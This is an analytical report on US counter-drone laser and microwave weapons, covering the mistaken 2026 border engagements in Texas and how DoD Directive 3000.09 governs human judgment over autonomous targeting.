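The evidence is strongest for LOCUST. AeroVironment describes automated checks that begin only after an operator presses the fire button, and Colonel McLellan of the counter-drone task force told DefenseScoop that "you almost have to force it to fire". Both accounts describe a laser that fires only after a person commands it, which fits the US category of a semi-autonomous weapon system. However, neither source is disinterested, and neither rules out the Army adding an automatic mode.

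The selective shot in Indiana is weaker evidence about Leonidas. The weapon hit the drone a person had chosen, but this does not show whether it can also choose targets itself, or whether a person or the weapon would choose them when a unit faces 50 drones.

### What a game controller shows about control

The operator of LOCUST steers it with an Xbox controller. Boeing had already used one for a truck-mounted Army laser, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *A Military Contractor Just Went Ahead And Used an Xbox Controller* (2014). Software now gives operators more help. According to Westman (2026), in *Demystifying Directed Energy Starts at the Trigger*, AI "guides the user's hand to snap to the target". Westman, a senior director at AeroVironment, reports that Hegseth destroyed a drone within minutes of a brief introduction, and that sailors on the aircraft carrier USS George H.W. Bush hit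 all their targets after less than an hour of training. He does not give the number of targets.

Seeing someone hold the controller is good evidence that they took part in the shot, but weak evidence of how much they decided. Every drone on a test range is a target, so Hegseth did not have to find out whether the one on his screen belonged to the border police. An hour may be enough to learn to aim and fire, but it is too short to learn when the software's labels are likely to be wrong. Hawley considers that knowledge essential for supervising an automated defence.

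Aiming assistance can change which drone the beam hits. Suppose the software locks onto the nearest drone within half a degree of where the operator points, which is about 26 metres at a range of three kilometres. A friendly drone is flying 20 metres from a hostile one, and the operator aims for the hostile drone but points 12 metres off, towards the friendly one. The friendly drone is now only 8 metres from the aim point, so the software locks onto it. The operator may still notice the error if the display clearly marks the locked drone and firing requires a separate press. If one press both locks and fires, the operator will fire on the friendly drone by accident.

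QOSHE's *Why the Pentagon loves Xbox controllers for laser weapons* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article, warns that people may keep little direct control as AI takes over targeting and tracking. Losing direct control over tracking hardly matters, but losing it over targeting is more troubling because "targeting" can include choosing which drone to attack.

The controller also does not rule out an automatic mode, because a computer could send the same electronic commands that the controller uses to steer, lock and fire. A software update could in principle give a laser an automatic mode like that of the Phalanx gun while the controller stayed plugged in. An inspector would have to examine the software and the unit's orders to learn whether that is possible.

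### Heat, dust and a test report that never appeared

The Army's most ambitious attempt to field a laser before LOCUST X3 put 50-kilowatt lasers on Stryker armoured vehicles to stop drones, rockets and mortar rounds. The Army sent four of them overseas in February 2024. Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, told lawmakers that the laser was "proving challenging to incorporate into a vehicle that has to move around constantly", according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Challenges With Stryker-Mounted 50KW Laser Prototypes Deployed To CENTCOM*. Soldiers struggled with heat and the amount of electronics. The Army later judged the system "not mature enough" for regular procurement, according to Laser Wars' *The US Military Wants to Demonstrate Battle-Ready Laser Weapons in 2 Years*.

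All four vehicles were back in the United States by November 2024. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, had planned to publish a report on their performance. It dropped the plan once the Army abandoned the programme, according to DOT&E's *Directed Energy Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (DE M-SHORAD)*. That left the public without an official assessment of one of the few American lasers to have faced real operating conditions. Most of the success rates published since then come from companies or demonstrations. The Army counted eight kills for the LOCUST X3 prototype in an October event, for example, but a success rate cannot be calculated without the number of attempts.

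GAO recommended that the Navy document how it collects and uses feedback from the sailors who try its directed energy prototypes. The Navy agreed and is preparing a report card on one system's reliability, upkeep, supplies and training, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open. Sailors' feedback could also reveal problems with control, such as a confusing target marker or a stop button that is hard to reach.

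Dirty air near the ground or the sea affects control more directly because it shortens a laser's reach. Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who led the Army's work on these prototypes, told Defense One (2025) that soldiers in tests at Fort Sill preferred weapons they already trusted. He wanted them to trust the laser enough to let a drone come closer before firing.

If dust cut the laser's reach to 1 kilometre, the crew in the earlier example, who detected the group of drones at 2 kilometres, would gain 25 seconds to identify them before they came within range. But the laser would then have only 17.5 seconds to fire, enough for three drones instead of eight, so each wrong choice of target would waste a larger share of its firing time. Dust may also blur the camera picture that the crew would use to choose targets.

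### Golden Dome and automated command networks

Golden Dome, the US plan for a missile shield over the whole country, would connect existing radars and weapons with new ones, including lasers. Its director, General Michael Guetlein, told Congress in April 2026 that it would use artificial intelligence to link them, according to The Washington Times.

The first large test that officials have described took place at White Sands in June. Hegseth said that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats", including drones and cruise missiles. He mentioned directed energy in the same sentence but did not make clear whether the system controlled the lasers or only other weapons. His wording also leaves open whether the system chose each target itself or worked through a group that a commander had already approved,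 and someone watching the test might not have been able to tell the difference.

Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the deputy director, said the first Golden Dome tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons (DefenseScoop, *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). Larger tests are planned, but in August their funding still depended on Congress.

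How such a network affects a laser crew depends on what it is allowed to do. LOCUST's command system can already block a shot when a protected aircraft is nearby. If it blocks one by mistake, the crew loses a chance to fire. A network that assigns targets can cause more serious errors, because a wrong label on one radar's track could reach every crew at once. Each crew might then take the others' agreement as confirmation, although all were relying on the same mistake. If the network also fired the laser, no one would be left to check the target through the laser's camera and reject the label.

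The Pentagon is developing lasers to defend against cruise missiles. It awarded two contracts in July 2026 under the Joint Laser Weapon System programme, which could be worth up to $847 million. Lockheed Martin (2026) says it will develop a 500-kilowatt laser in a shipping container. Axios reports that the programme's first prototypes will produce 150 kilowatts. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has promised to demonstrate directed energy within Golden Dome by the summer of 2028.

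A more powerful laser can still leave time for a person to approve every shot. The earlier estimate for a 300-kilowatt laser, scaled to 500 kilowatts, gives about 1.5 seconds to melt through a centimetre of aluminium 20 kilometres away. Suppose the laser needs 3 seconds per missile in all, and several subsonic missiles appear together at 25 kilometres. The crew has 20 seconds before the missiles come within range, and the laser then has 76 seconds to fire, enough for 25 missiles. An operator who takes 3 seconds per approval can approve the first shot during the wait and each later one while the laser fires at the previous missile, so requiring approval would not reduce the number of missiles the laser could destroy.

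The estimate assumes clear air. Haze, or heating of the air by the beam, could shorten the laser's range considerably. If the range were only 5 kilometres, as in the earlier missile example, the laser could stop five missiles, and the operator could still approve each one in time.

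## Two mistaken laser engagements in Texas in 2026

In February 2026, US personnel twice fired an Army LOCUST laser near the Mexican border at objects they had misidentified. The first was apparently a party balloon, and the second was a US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone. People operated the laser both times, and there is no reported evidence that it fired by itself.

| | Near Fort Bliss | Near Fort Hancock |
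|---|---|---|
| Date of the shot | Shortly before 10 February; exact day unclear | Almost certainly 25 February |
| Who fired | CBP staff | Troops of Joint Task Force – Southern Border |
| Who gave permission | Hegseth approved the loan of the laser; nobody has disclosed who approved the shot | The task force had authority to fire; nobody has disclosed who approved the shot |
| What they thought it was | A drug cartel's drone | A threatening drone |
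| What it probably was | One or more Mylar balloons | A small CBP drone |
| What was missing | A finished FAA safety review | Notice from CBP that its drone was flying |

### A balloon near Fort Bliss

In January, Hegseth signed an agreement to lend the laser to the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CBP, an official told Fox News. The military's border task force trained CBP staff to use it, but its own troops were not authorized to shoot down drones in the area, according to DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026). Federal law limits where the military can use such weapons at home, and *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example* (Altman, 2026) says this is a large part of why CBP was involved.

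The FAA was still assessing the danger to other aircraft. It had warned the Pentagon that it would have to close nearby airspace if it did not get enough time and information to finish. The two agencies planned to discuss the laser on 20 February, but CBP fired it before then.

Late on Tuesday 10 February, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso up to 18,000 feet. An air traffic controller told a pilot over the radio that controllers had learned of the closure only 30 to 60 minutes earlier. Muntean, Bertrand and colleagues point out in *Surprise US military plans to use counter-drone laser* that the closure would have expired the day after the planned meeting. The FAA lifted it after about eight hours. It reportedly did so in exchange for a Pentagon promise to delay further tests until the safety review was complete, according to a Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post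 (2026).

Because of the closure, airlines cancelled more than a dozen flights, and medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, 45 miles away. El Paso's mayor complained that the FAA had not consulted the city, the airport or the hospitals.

Officials have given conflicting accounts of what the laser hit. The Trump administration said cartel drones had entered US airspace and the military had disabled them. An official quoted in NPR's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) said CBP had shot down one suspected drone, which now appeared to be a party balloon. A source told Muntean and colleagues that there were four balloons. A congressional aide told Reuters that CBP had reportedly taken down four suspected cartel drones. These may have been the same four balloons, mistaken by the crew for drones. The Associated Press' *US military used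 laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the laser did not hit a target.

The balloon account has the best support. Several news organisations heard it from their own sources, and officials had little reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake. Senator Maria Cantwell, who wrote to the agencies after a classified briefing, also concluded that the laser did not appear to have stopped any specific drone threat. The number of balloons is uncertain.

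The crew had some reason to expect a drone. Officials told Congress that they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the second half of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. That helps explain why someone would mistake a shiny object in the sky for a drone, but not why nobody ruled out a balloon before firing.

### A CBP drone near Fort Hancock

About two weeks later, the task force's troops shot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, roughly 50 miles southeast of El Paso. This time they were authorized to fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Troops downed Customs and Border Protection drone in Texas*. In the Daily Herald's *US military used a laser to shoot down a Border Protection drone*, a Pentagon official citing an initial assessment said the troops suspected a threat because CBP had not told the military it was flying a drone in the area.

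In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the FAA described a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and with no commercial aircraft nearby. They did not explain why it had seemed threatening.

The Associated Press dated the shot to Thursday 26 February, but DefenseScoop dated it to Wednesday 25 February. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Laser Downs Customs Border Patrol Drone in Texas* (2026) cites two people who said the FAA learned of the shot on that Wednesday, after it had happened. Wednesday is therefore much more likely. The FAA expanded its flight restriction and the news became public on Thursday, which probably explains the later date.

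The drone's value is also in dispute. DroneXL (2026) relayed an estimate from congressional aides of about $30 million, a plausible price for a large aircraft such as the Reaper. But US officials confirmed that the drone was small, according to *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026). The officials' description seems more reliable, and it makes the $30 million figure hard to believe. The agencies have not published the drone's model or price.

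Sources also disagree about whether the military coordinated with the FAA before firing. One told DefenseScoop that it had, but Bloomberg's sources said that it had not. The FAA already had a flight restriction around Fort Hancock, and the first source may have been referring to that. Coordination would have helped the troops identify the drone only if the FAA knew about CBP's flight.

The expanded restriction ran until 24 June. It let air ambulances and rescue flights enter if they contacted air traffic controllers, who would coordinate with the task force. Medical crews had not had this option in El Paso.

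### What the agencies admitted

The agencies disagreed about what the law required. The Pentagon and CBP told congressional aides that they could use the laser without the FAA's prior approval. According to AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone*, Pentagon officials accepted that they had to coordinate with the FAA but did not think this meant they needed its permission. On that reading, an agency may use the laser over the FAA's objection, and the FAA can respond only by keeping other aircraft away, which is roughly what happened in El Paso.

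Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that closing El Paso's airspace was not a mistake and that he did not think poor communication had caused the problems. But at a classified briefing on 4 March, leaders of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FAA acknowledged serious coordination failures, according to the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). That account comes from Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, but its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, also said that coordination "fell far below what should have happened".

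Senator Duckworth, a Democrat, asked the inspectors general of the three departments to investigate both incidents together (Duckworth, 2026). In June, a House committee passed amendments that would require a report on the El Paso closure and on coordination between the agencies (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*). No findings from any inquiry appear to be public, so what is known comes mostly from anonymous officials. None of them has described what the crews saw on their screens, how long they watched or whether the software had labelled the object a drone.

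### What the White Sands tests left open

The incidents prompted the Pentagon and the FAA to bring forward the tests at White Sands on 7 and 8 March, in which about half a dozen other agencies took part. In the tests, the laser did no structural damage to a grounded Boeing 767 fuselage, and it shut down automatically when it detected the position signal of an airliner near its line of aim.

The published result for the fuselage covers up to eight seconds of fire at the laser's maximum effective range, where the beam is weakest. At half that distance, the same laser could focus its beam to about four times the intensity. Testers also fired from other distances, but officials have not published those results separately. Those results matter near El Paso because Fort Bliss and its airfield lie just north of the commercial airport, so an airliner could pass much closer to a laser there. DefenseScoop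 also reported that it was unclear whether the tests covered all of an aircraft's technology.

On 10 April, the FAA (2026) announced that the laser had proper safety controls and did "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". In the same announcement, its administrator, Bryan Bedford, said that such systems "do not present an increased risk to the flying public". Taken literally, Bedford's statement rules out any added risk, while the first statement allows for a small risk that the FAA considers acceptable. The agencies signed a safety agreement that day but published neither the agreement nor the test results, so outsiders cannot tell which statement the data support, or whether the finding depends on conditions such as a minimum distance from an airport.

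Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of AeroVironment, which makes LOCUST, had already told the television programme 60 Minutes that the tests were meant to show the laser "cannot and will not defeat or harm a commercial airliner". This claim is stronger than either of the FAA's, and Nawabi has a commercial interest in the laser.

The tests were designed to answer the FAA's concerns about passing aircraft. Officials said the tests included friendly and unknown aircraft, but did not say whether a crew ever had to work out if its target drone was friendly. A finding that the laser is safe for airliners would have been useful before the shot near El Paso, but it would not have helped the troops at Fort Hancock, who fired at the wrong drone with no airliner nearby.

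By September, military officials were describing regular coordination with the FAA, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* (2026). But when Joint Task Force – Southern Border (2026) announced its August shootdowns, it did not say whether its crews had first checked for CBP flights.

### The November memorandum

On 9 November, the departments of Defense, Transportation, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice announced a memorandum on how to test and deploy counter-drone systems in the United States. *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the FAA will assess the safety of proposed systems, recommend ways to reduce risks, and restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is necessary. The agencies will eventually share a list of approved technologies.

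They have not published the memorandum. Liam McKenna, the FAA's acting deputy administrator, said anyone who wants the text must file a freedom of information request, and officials would then determine "how public it actually is" (Vincent, 2026, *Counter-UAS task force turns to Intelligence Community for input*).

An early FAA review, as publicly described, might have settled the safety question in El Paso before CBP fired. But officials have not disclosed whether an agency must wait for that review to finish. If it does not have to, the same dispute could lead to another sudden closure. Hegseth's memo treating delays in counter-drone action as a risk may add to the pressure not to wait.

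It is much less clear that the memorandum would prevent another mistaken engagement like the one at Fort Hancock. It covers information sharing, according to IANS's *USA expand counter-drone cooperation* (2026), but the agencies have not said whether this includes the live positions of their own drones. Even if a list of approved technologies confirms that a laser is safe to use near aircraft, the laser's crew cannot use that list to find out who owns the drone on their screen.

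### Which safeguards would have stopped each shot

A rule that a person must authorize every shot would probably have changed nothing in either case, because people were already making the decision. They lacked a correct identification of the target and, near El Paso, an agreement with the FAA. Software would have had the same gaps in its data, so these cases don't show that it would have done better. A wrong label from the software may have contributed to the mistakes.

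The table compares the measures that might have helped.

| Measure | Balloon near Fort Bliss | CBP drone near Fort Hancock |
|---|---|---|
| Finished FAA review before first use | Would have delayed the shot and probably avoided the closure | Would not have identified the drone |
| Live data on friendly flights | Would not have identified a balloon | Would probably have stopped the shot |
| Registry of friendly drones | No help | Helpful only if linked to live positions |
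| Second confirmation | Helpful if based on new evidence, such as the wind | Would probably have stopped the shot if it included a call to CBP |
| Safety interlock | Could have protected airliners, but not the balloon | Helpful only if the drone sent a signal that the interlock recognised |

Live flight data would have been the most direct way to prevent the mistake at Fort Hancock, because the laser crew would have been unlikely to confuse a CBP drone marked on their display with a cartel's. But the same display could have made the first mistake, which involved a balloon, more likely. The balloon would not have appeared in the flight data, so it would have looked like an intruder.

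A registry alone is much weaker, because it lists a drone's owner but not its location. The Department of Homeland Security estimates that the United States already has more than 1.7 million registered drones, and a crew cannot read a registration number from three kilometres away. To identify a drone, the crew would need the drone to broadcast its identity or CBP to report its position.

The interlock on LOCUST probably could not have prevented either mistake. The automatic checks that AeroVironment describes presumably also ran in February and did not block either shot. Balloons and many small drones send no identification signal.

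A second confirmation helps only if it adds information. Defense Department personnel were reportedly present when CBP fired near El Paso, so there may already have been a second observer. If both observers looked at the same picture and expected a drone, they could easily have made the same mistake. Comparing the object's movement with the wind would have been a better test. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a free balloon drifts about 300 metres downwind in a minute, whereas a drone can hover or fly against the wind.

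At Fort Hancock, the obvious second confirmation was a telephone call to CBP. Crews usually have time to call about a lone drone that is only watching the border, and nobody has reported that the CBP drone was diving at anyone. A 60-second call would have taken too long in the earlier example of a group attack on a base, where the defenders had only 42.5 seconds. Calls would also be rare if crews made them only before firing. In late summer, when the lasers destroyed 11 drones in ten days, crews would have made about one call a day before those shots, plus any calls that led them not to fire. If CBP did not answer, the crew could keep watching the drone and fire only if it began to endanger someone.

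## What United States policy requires

People fired the laser at the wrong object in both Texas incidents, and the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons would probably not have prevented either. The policy mainly governs how the armed forces design, test and approve weapons that select targets. It gives commanders wide freedom to decide how closely a person controls each shot, and it exempts most automated base defences from its strictest check.

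The Department of Defense sets the rules in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They apply to lethal and non-lethal force, with or without a projectile, so they cover lasers and microwave weapons. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. According to a 2018 government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the appropriate level can differ between weapons and even between functions of one weapon. For example, a laser could require very little human judgment to keep its beam on a drone's propeller but a great deal to determine whose drone it is.

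### What counts as selecting a target

In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the targets, but software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones and choose when to fire.

The operator may also select a specific target group, which must be a distinct set, such as one flight of enemy aircraft. Thirty drones marked on a screen would qualify, but "any quadcopter north of the runway" would not.

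The boundary becomes unclear when the selected group changes. Just Security gives the example of a tank formation that scatters in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives to attack it. A group of drones could change in seconds. Suppose an operator selects 30 drones, and ten seconds later they have split into three groups and five new drones have joined them. If the software has kept the 30 original tracks, it can still distinguish the selected drones from the new ones. If it has stored only an area of sky, it will also fire at drones that nobody selected, which in effect makes the weapon autonomous. The directive sets no time limit on a selection and no method for recording it.

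United States policy does not set a minimum for how carefully the operator must look. An operator who accepts every item on the software's list in half a second has formally selected them all. The display must be easy for trained operators to understand and must clearly show which actions the person performs and which the system performs. The system's data sources must also be transparent to "relevant personnel", but those could be engineers reviewing the system later rather than the crew on duty.

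### Senior review and its four exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Pentagon's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must approve it both times. The third official is the head of research and engineering for the first review and the head of acquisition for the second. Fielding includes the operational use of prototypes, so calling a laser experimental does not exempt it from the second review if soldiers are using it to defend a base.

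The officials must verify that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment and that its design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target. The second check matters particularly for a beam that can injure a pilot far behind the drone. Before fielding, they also examine the test results, training and legal review, and check whether engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

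Four kinds of weapon do not need this review.

| Exempt weapon | Main conditions | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | It has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously | A laser that fires only at drones an operator has selected |
| Supervised defence of people | It engages objects, as local defence of a staffed base or crewed vehicle or ship against time-critical or saturation attacks | The Phalanx gun on a ship |
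| Supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles | It engages objects that threaten uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations | A laser that protects a robot boat |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | It engages objects, in accordance with the Pentagon's policy on non-lethal weapons | Some jammers |

An exemption removes only the senior review. The weapon still needs realistic testing, a legal review, trained operators and a design that allows human judgment. Pentagon guidance must also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, once before development and again before fielding. Those documents would be the best evidence of how the Pentagon classifies LOCUST or Leonidas, but it does not appear to have published any.

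The exemptions depend on both a weapon's design and its use. Combatant commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. Moving an automatic laser from a staffed base to an unstaffed one could therefore require a senior review, even if the hardware stayed the same. A software update that gave a semi-autonomous laser an automatic mode could also require a review, unless another exemption covered the new mode.

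The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The waiver provision has no time limit and leaves the other duties in place.

### Testing and later changes

The directive requires tests under realistic conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. The directive lacks detailed protocols, but it requires testers to confirm that AI is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram it on new data.

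These requirements would apply to the AI targeting software in the LOCUST X3. Burning every drone on an empty range would be only part of a realistic test, because an adversary may fly a model the software has never seen, or one that friendly forces also use. If AeroVironment retrained the software to recognize a new drone, the Army would have to check that the update had not weakened critical safety features. A new operating state, such as an automatic mode, could require further tests.

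The directive's aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The Pentagon expressly rejects achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. The directive gives no number for what is acceptable. A rate of one friendly aircraft hit per 1,000 encounters might be acceptable to the commander of a ship under missile attack but unacceptable at Fort Bliss, which is next to a commercial airport.

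### What the 2023 revision changed

The first version dates from November 2012. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that the 2023 revision expanded it from 15 pages to 24, adding a flow chart, ethical principles for AI and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits. The article quotes Michael Horowitz, who led the Pentagon office responsible for it, as calling the revision "not a major policy change".

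Two changes affect air defence. The exemption for supervised defences now expressly includes networked defence, in which the weapon is not located at the base it protects, and a separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles. The new definition of an autonomous weapon also drops the word "human" from "human operator", the phrase used in the 2012 definition quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. Software still cannot fill that role, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

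Outsiders cannot tell whether the senior review is strict, because little information about it is public. Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the Pentagon had ever triggered the complete process before the revision. Every automated weapon may have fitted an exemption, or programme managers may have avoided proposing weapons that did not. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials later repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that they were still largely silent in June 2026.

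### No requirement for a human in the loop

In 2021, Colonel Pelini said his office had no authority to take the human out of the loop. That may have reflected narrower rules for his office, but it was wrong as a description of the directive, as analysts at CSIS, a research institute in Washington, have pointed out. The directive sets out how to get autonomous weapons approved, which would make no sense if it banned them.

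The directive does not require a human operator to be in the loop, and the Congressional Research Service writes that US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports". The misunderstanding has persisted inside the Pentagon, where an official told NOTUS in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the department uses autonomous capabilities. CNN received the same statement.

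The official's statement could be true in a very loose sense, since a person always decides to switch a weapon on. On that reading, a commander who pre-authorized a laser at dusk would still be in the loop when it fired at three in the morning, even if no one looked at the target. The official also promised a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" but did not say whether firing at a drone is one.

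US policy permits autonomous weapons, but this does not show that the United States has fielded them for attack. According to Just Security, there is no known report that the US military has authorized an offensive autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon has not directly denied authorizing one. By contrast, Phalanx, a defensive weapon, has had an automatic mode for decades.

### Six cases

The table applies the 2023 text to lasers and microwave weapons. Its entries are interpretations of the policy, because the Pentagon has not published its own classifications of these weapons.

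| Case | Category | Senior review needed? |
|---|---|---|
| A laser fires only at drones that an operator authorizes one by one | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The same laser fires automatically to defend a staffed base, with a supervisor | Operator-supervised autonomous | No, if the attack is time-critical or a saturation attack |
| A microwave weapon fires at one swarm that an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
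| A microwave weapon fires at any drone that enters a sector | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| A laser fires automatically at drones near an unattended site | Autonomous | Yes |
| A Customs and Border Protection officer fires a borrowed laser | Depends on the laser's design and use | The directive does not bind the officer's agency |

The first case is simple if the laser has no automatic mode. If it has one that the Army intends to use, the first exemption no longer applies, even if operators normally authorize every shot. A weapon that can operate automatically, but that nobody intends to use that way, is harder to classify. Policy alone may keep it semi-autonomous, as with the Altius drone, and a commander could then change its real category with an order.

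In the second case, a group of attack drones 42.5 seconds from the base is clearly a time-critical attack, but a single drone that hovers and films the runway probably is not. The Defense Secretary's guidance of December 2025 lets commanders act beyond the boundary of a base, according to ExecutiveGov. When the Pentagon announced the guidance, General Ross, the head of the counter-drone task force, said that unauthorized flights are a surveillance threat even before they cross that boundary. That may give a commander grounds to shoot down the hovering drone, but surveillance still does not count as an attack under the exemption. A person should therefore be the one to select that drone as a target, and usually has time to do so.

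The definition of a supervised weapon requires that an operator be able to intervene, but it does not limit how many weapons one person may supervise or require that person to watch the screen throughout. A tired operator responsible for six lasers might satisfy the definition, although leaving the controls unattended all night would be hard to reconcile with the word "supervised".

The selected swarm in the third case is a specific target group, even though the operator has not examined each drone. But the microwave cone may also contain aircraft that the operator did not select. The directive addresses a similar problem with homing missiles, which count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only selected targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. A microwave crew could apply the same principle by checking the cone for other aircraft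 just before firing.

At an unattended site, what the weapon defends matters more than where it is. The second exemption could cover a laser on an empty hill that protects a staffed base two kilometres away, but not one that protects an unstaffed radar station beside it. The third exemption covers only vehicles and vessels, so a robot boat can have an automatic defence without senior review, while an unstaffed radar station cannot. The policy gives no reason for this difference. The armed forces could avoid the review by having a remote operator select each target over a data link, if the link is reliable.

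The last case resembles the shot near Fort Bliss, which The Cipher Brief's *Defending the Homeland* dates to Monday 9 February. The directive binds the Department of Defense and its components, but Customs and Border Protection belongs to another department. The Pentagon must still follow the directive when it develops or fields the laser. The directive has a provision for sales and transfers abroad, but none for lending a weapon to another US agency. The borrowing agency may have its own rules, and a loan agreement could close the gap by requiring it to keep the same limits on modes, training and targets.

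According to the Pentagon's announcement, the December guidance allows trained and certified contractors to operate systems against small drones. If they operate a laser for a military base, the directive still applies because the department is using the weapon.

### Can an operator terminate a microwave pulse?

The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator can do this with most current lasers but cannot stop a microwave pulse once it has started. If each pulse counted as a separate engagement, microwave weapons would therefore not qualify for the second or third exemption.

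That reading is probably too strict. A Phalanx crew cannot recall shells either, and the gun still counts as a supervised defence, so preventing the next shot must count as ending an engagement. But one pulse brought down 49 drones in Indiana, so with a microwave weapon much more of the damage may come from the first shot. A series of pulses gives a supervisor only slightly more chance to intervene. At an assumed rate of ten pulses a second, a supervisor who needs 3 seconds to recognize a mistake would stop the weapon after about 30 pulses.

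The better test is whether the operator has a real chance to intervene between the system's choice of target and the first pulse. A weapon that shows the operator everything in the cone and counts down for 10 seconds before firing would pass. One that fires as soon as drones are in range would pass only if a single pulse could not cause unacceptable damage, for example because the crew had confirmed that the airspace was otherwise empty. The same weapon might therefore pass over a desert range but fail beside a hospital's landing pad.

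The policy also requires the system itself to keep each engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or ask the operator before continuing. Software can do this much faster than a person, though a microwave weapon has to check the cone its beam covers before every pulse. The requirement applies to exempt weapons too, so an automatic laser at a staffed base would still need such limits.

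### Is a microwave weapon non-lethal?

The fourth exemption does not require supervision. If a microwave weapon qualifies, the Pentagon could field one that fires at any drone in a sector with nobody watching and without needing approval from the three senior officials. Whether it qualifies depends on the meaning of "non-lethal" and "non-kinetic", which the directive does not define.

A microwave weapon is non-kinetic because it fires no projectile, but whether it is non-lethal is harder to establish. The exemption covers only force used in accordance with a separate policy, DoDD 3000.03E. The Pentagon generally uses "non-lethal weapon" for a weapon designed to incapacitate people or equipment while minimizing deaths, permanent injury and unwanted damage. A weapon does not meet that description merely because its targets are uncrewed.

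Some facts favour the exemption. The beam attacks electronics, and brief disruption is often enough to bring down a quadcopter. The 2012 version of the directive gave "some forms of electronic attack" as an example of non-lethal, non-kinetic force, though the 2023 version dropped the example. But a strong pulse can destroy a circuit permanently, and the drone then falls on whatever is below, perhaps with a bomb attached. A pulse that disabled a helicopter in the beam's cone could kill the crew. One test in the directive's flow chart is whether a weapon "only" applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which would be difficult to show for a weapon with settings strong enough to endanger crewed aircraft.

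A weak signal that makes a drone land seems a reasonable candidate for the exemption, but a weapon built to make dozens of drones fall out of the sky does not, at least near people. The same distinction could apply to lasers, since the Navy's ODIN dazzles a drone's camera while HELIOS burns through the drone. The Pentagon has not publicly settled whether the exemption covers Leonidas or any similar weapon. Until it does, a commander who wants a microwave weapon to fire automatically would have a much stronger case under the policy if a person supervised the weapon and it defended a staffed base.

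### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. He gave the order in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version was publicly known by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest one available to the public. The Pentagon may have finished a draft or changed its procedures without announcing it.

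The memorandum offers some indication of what a new version might contain. It requires AI systems to respect the chain of command and to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That resembles a veto more than a requirement to authorize each shot. It suits a laser much better than a microwave pulse, which may do its damage before anyone can take corrective action. The memorandum does not mention appropriate levels of human judgment, but it does not require the Pentagon to drop them either.

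It also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly alter an AI system that US forces depend on. Hegseth had already told the department in January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A manufacturer might still decline to build an automatic mode into a laser. But it could not keep a remote switch to stop the Army from using such a mode, so any lasting limit would have to come from the government.

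In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Gallego asked what the rewrite would do about friendly fire. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. An enemy could try to make a US laser in Europe shoot down an ally's aircraft by feeding false data to its sensors, and the host country might then restrict or expel US forces. Gallego asked for an answer by 26 June and had received none when he spoke to NOTUS the week after he sent the letter.

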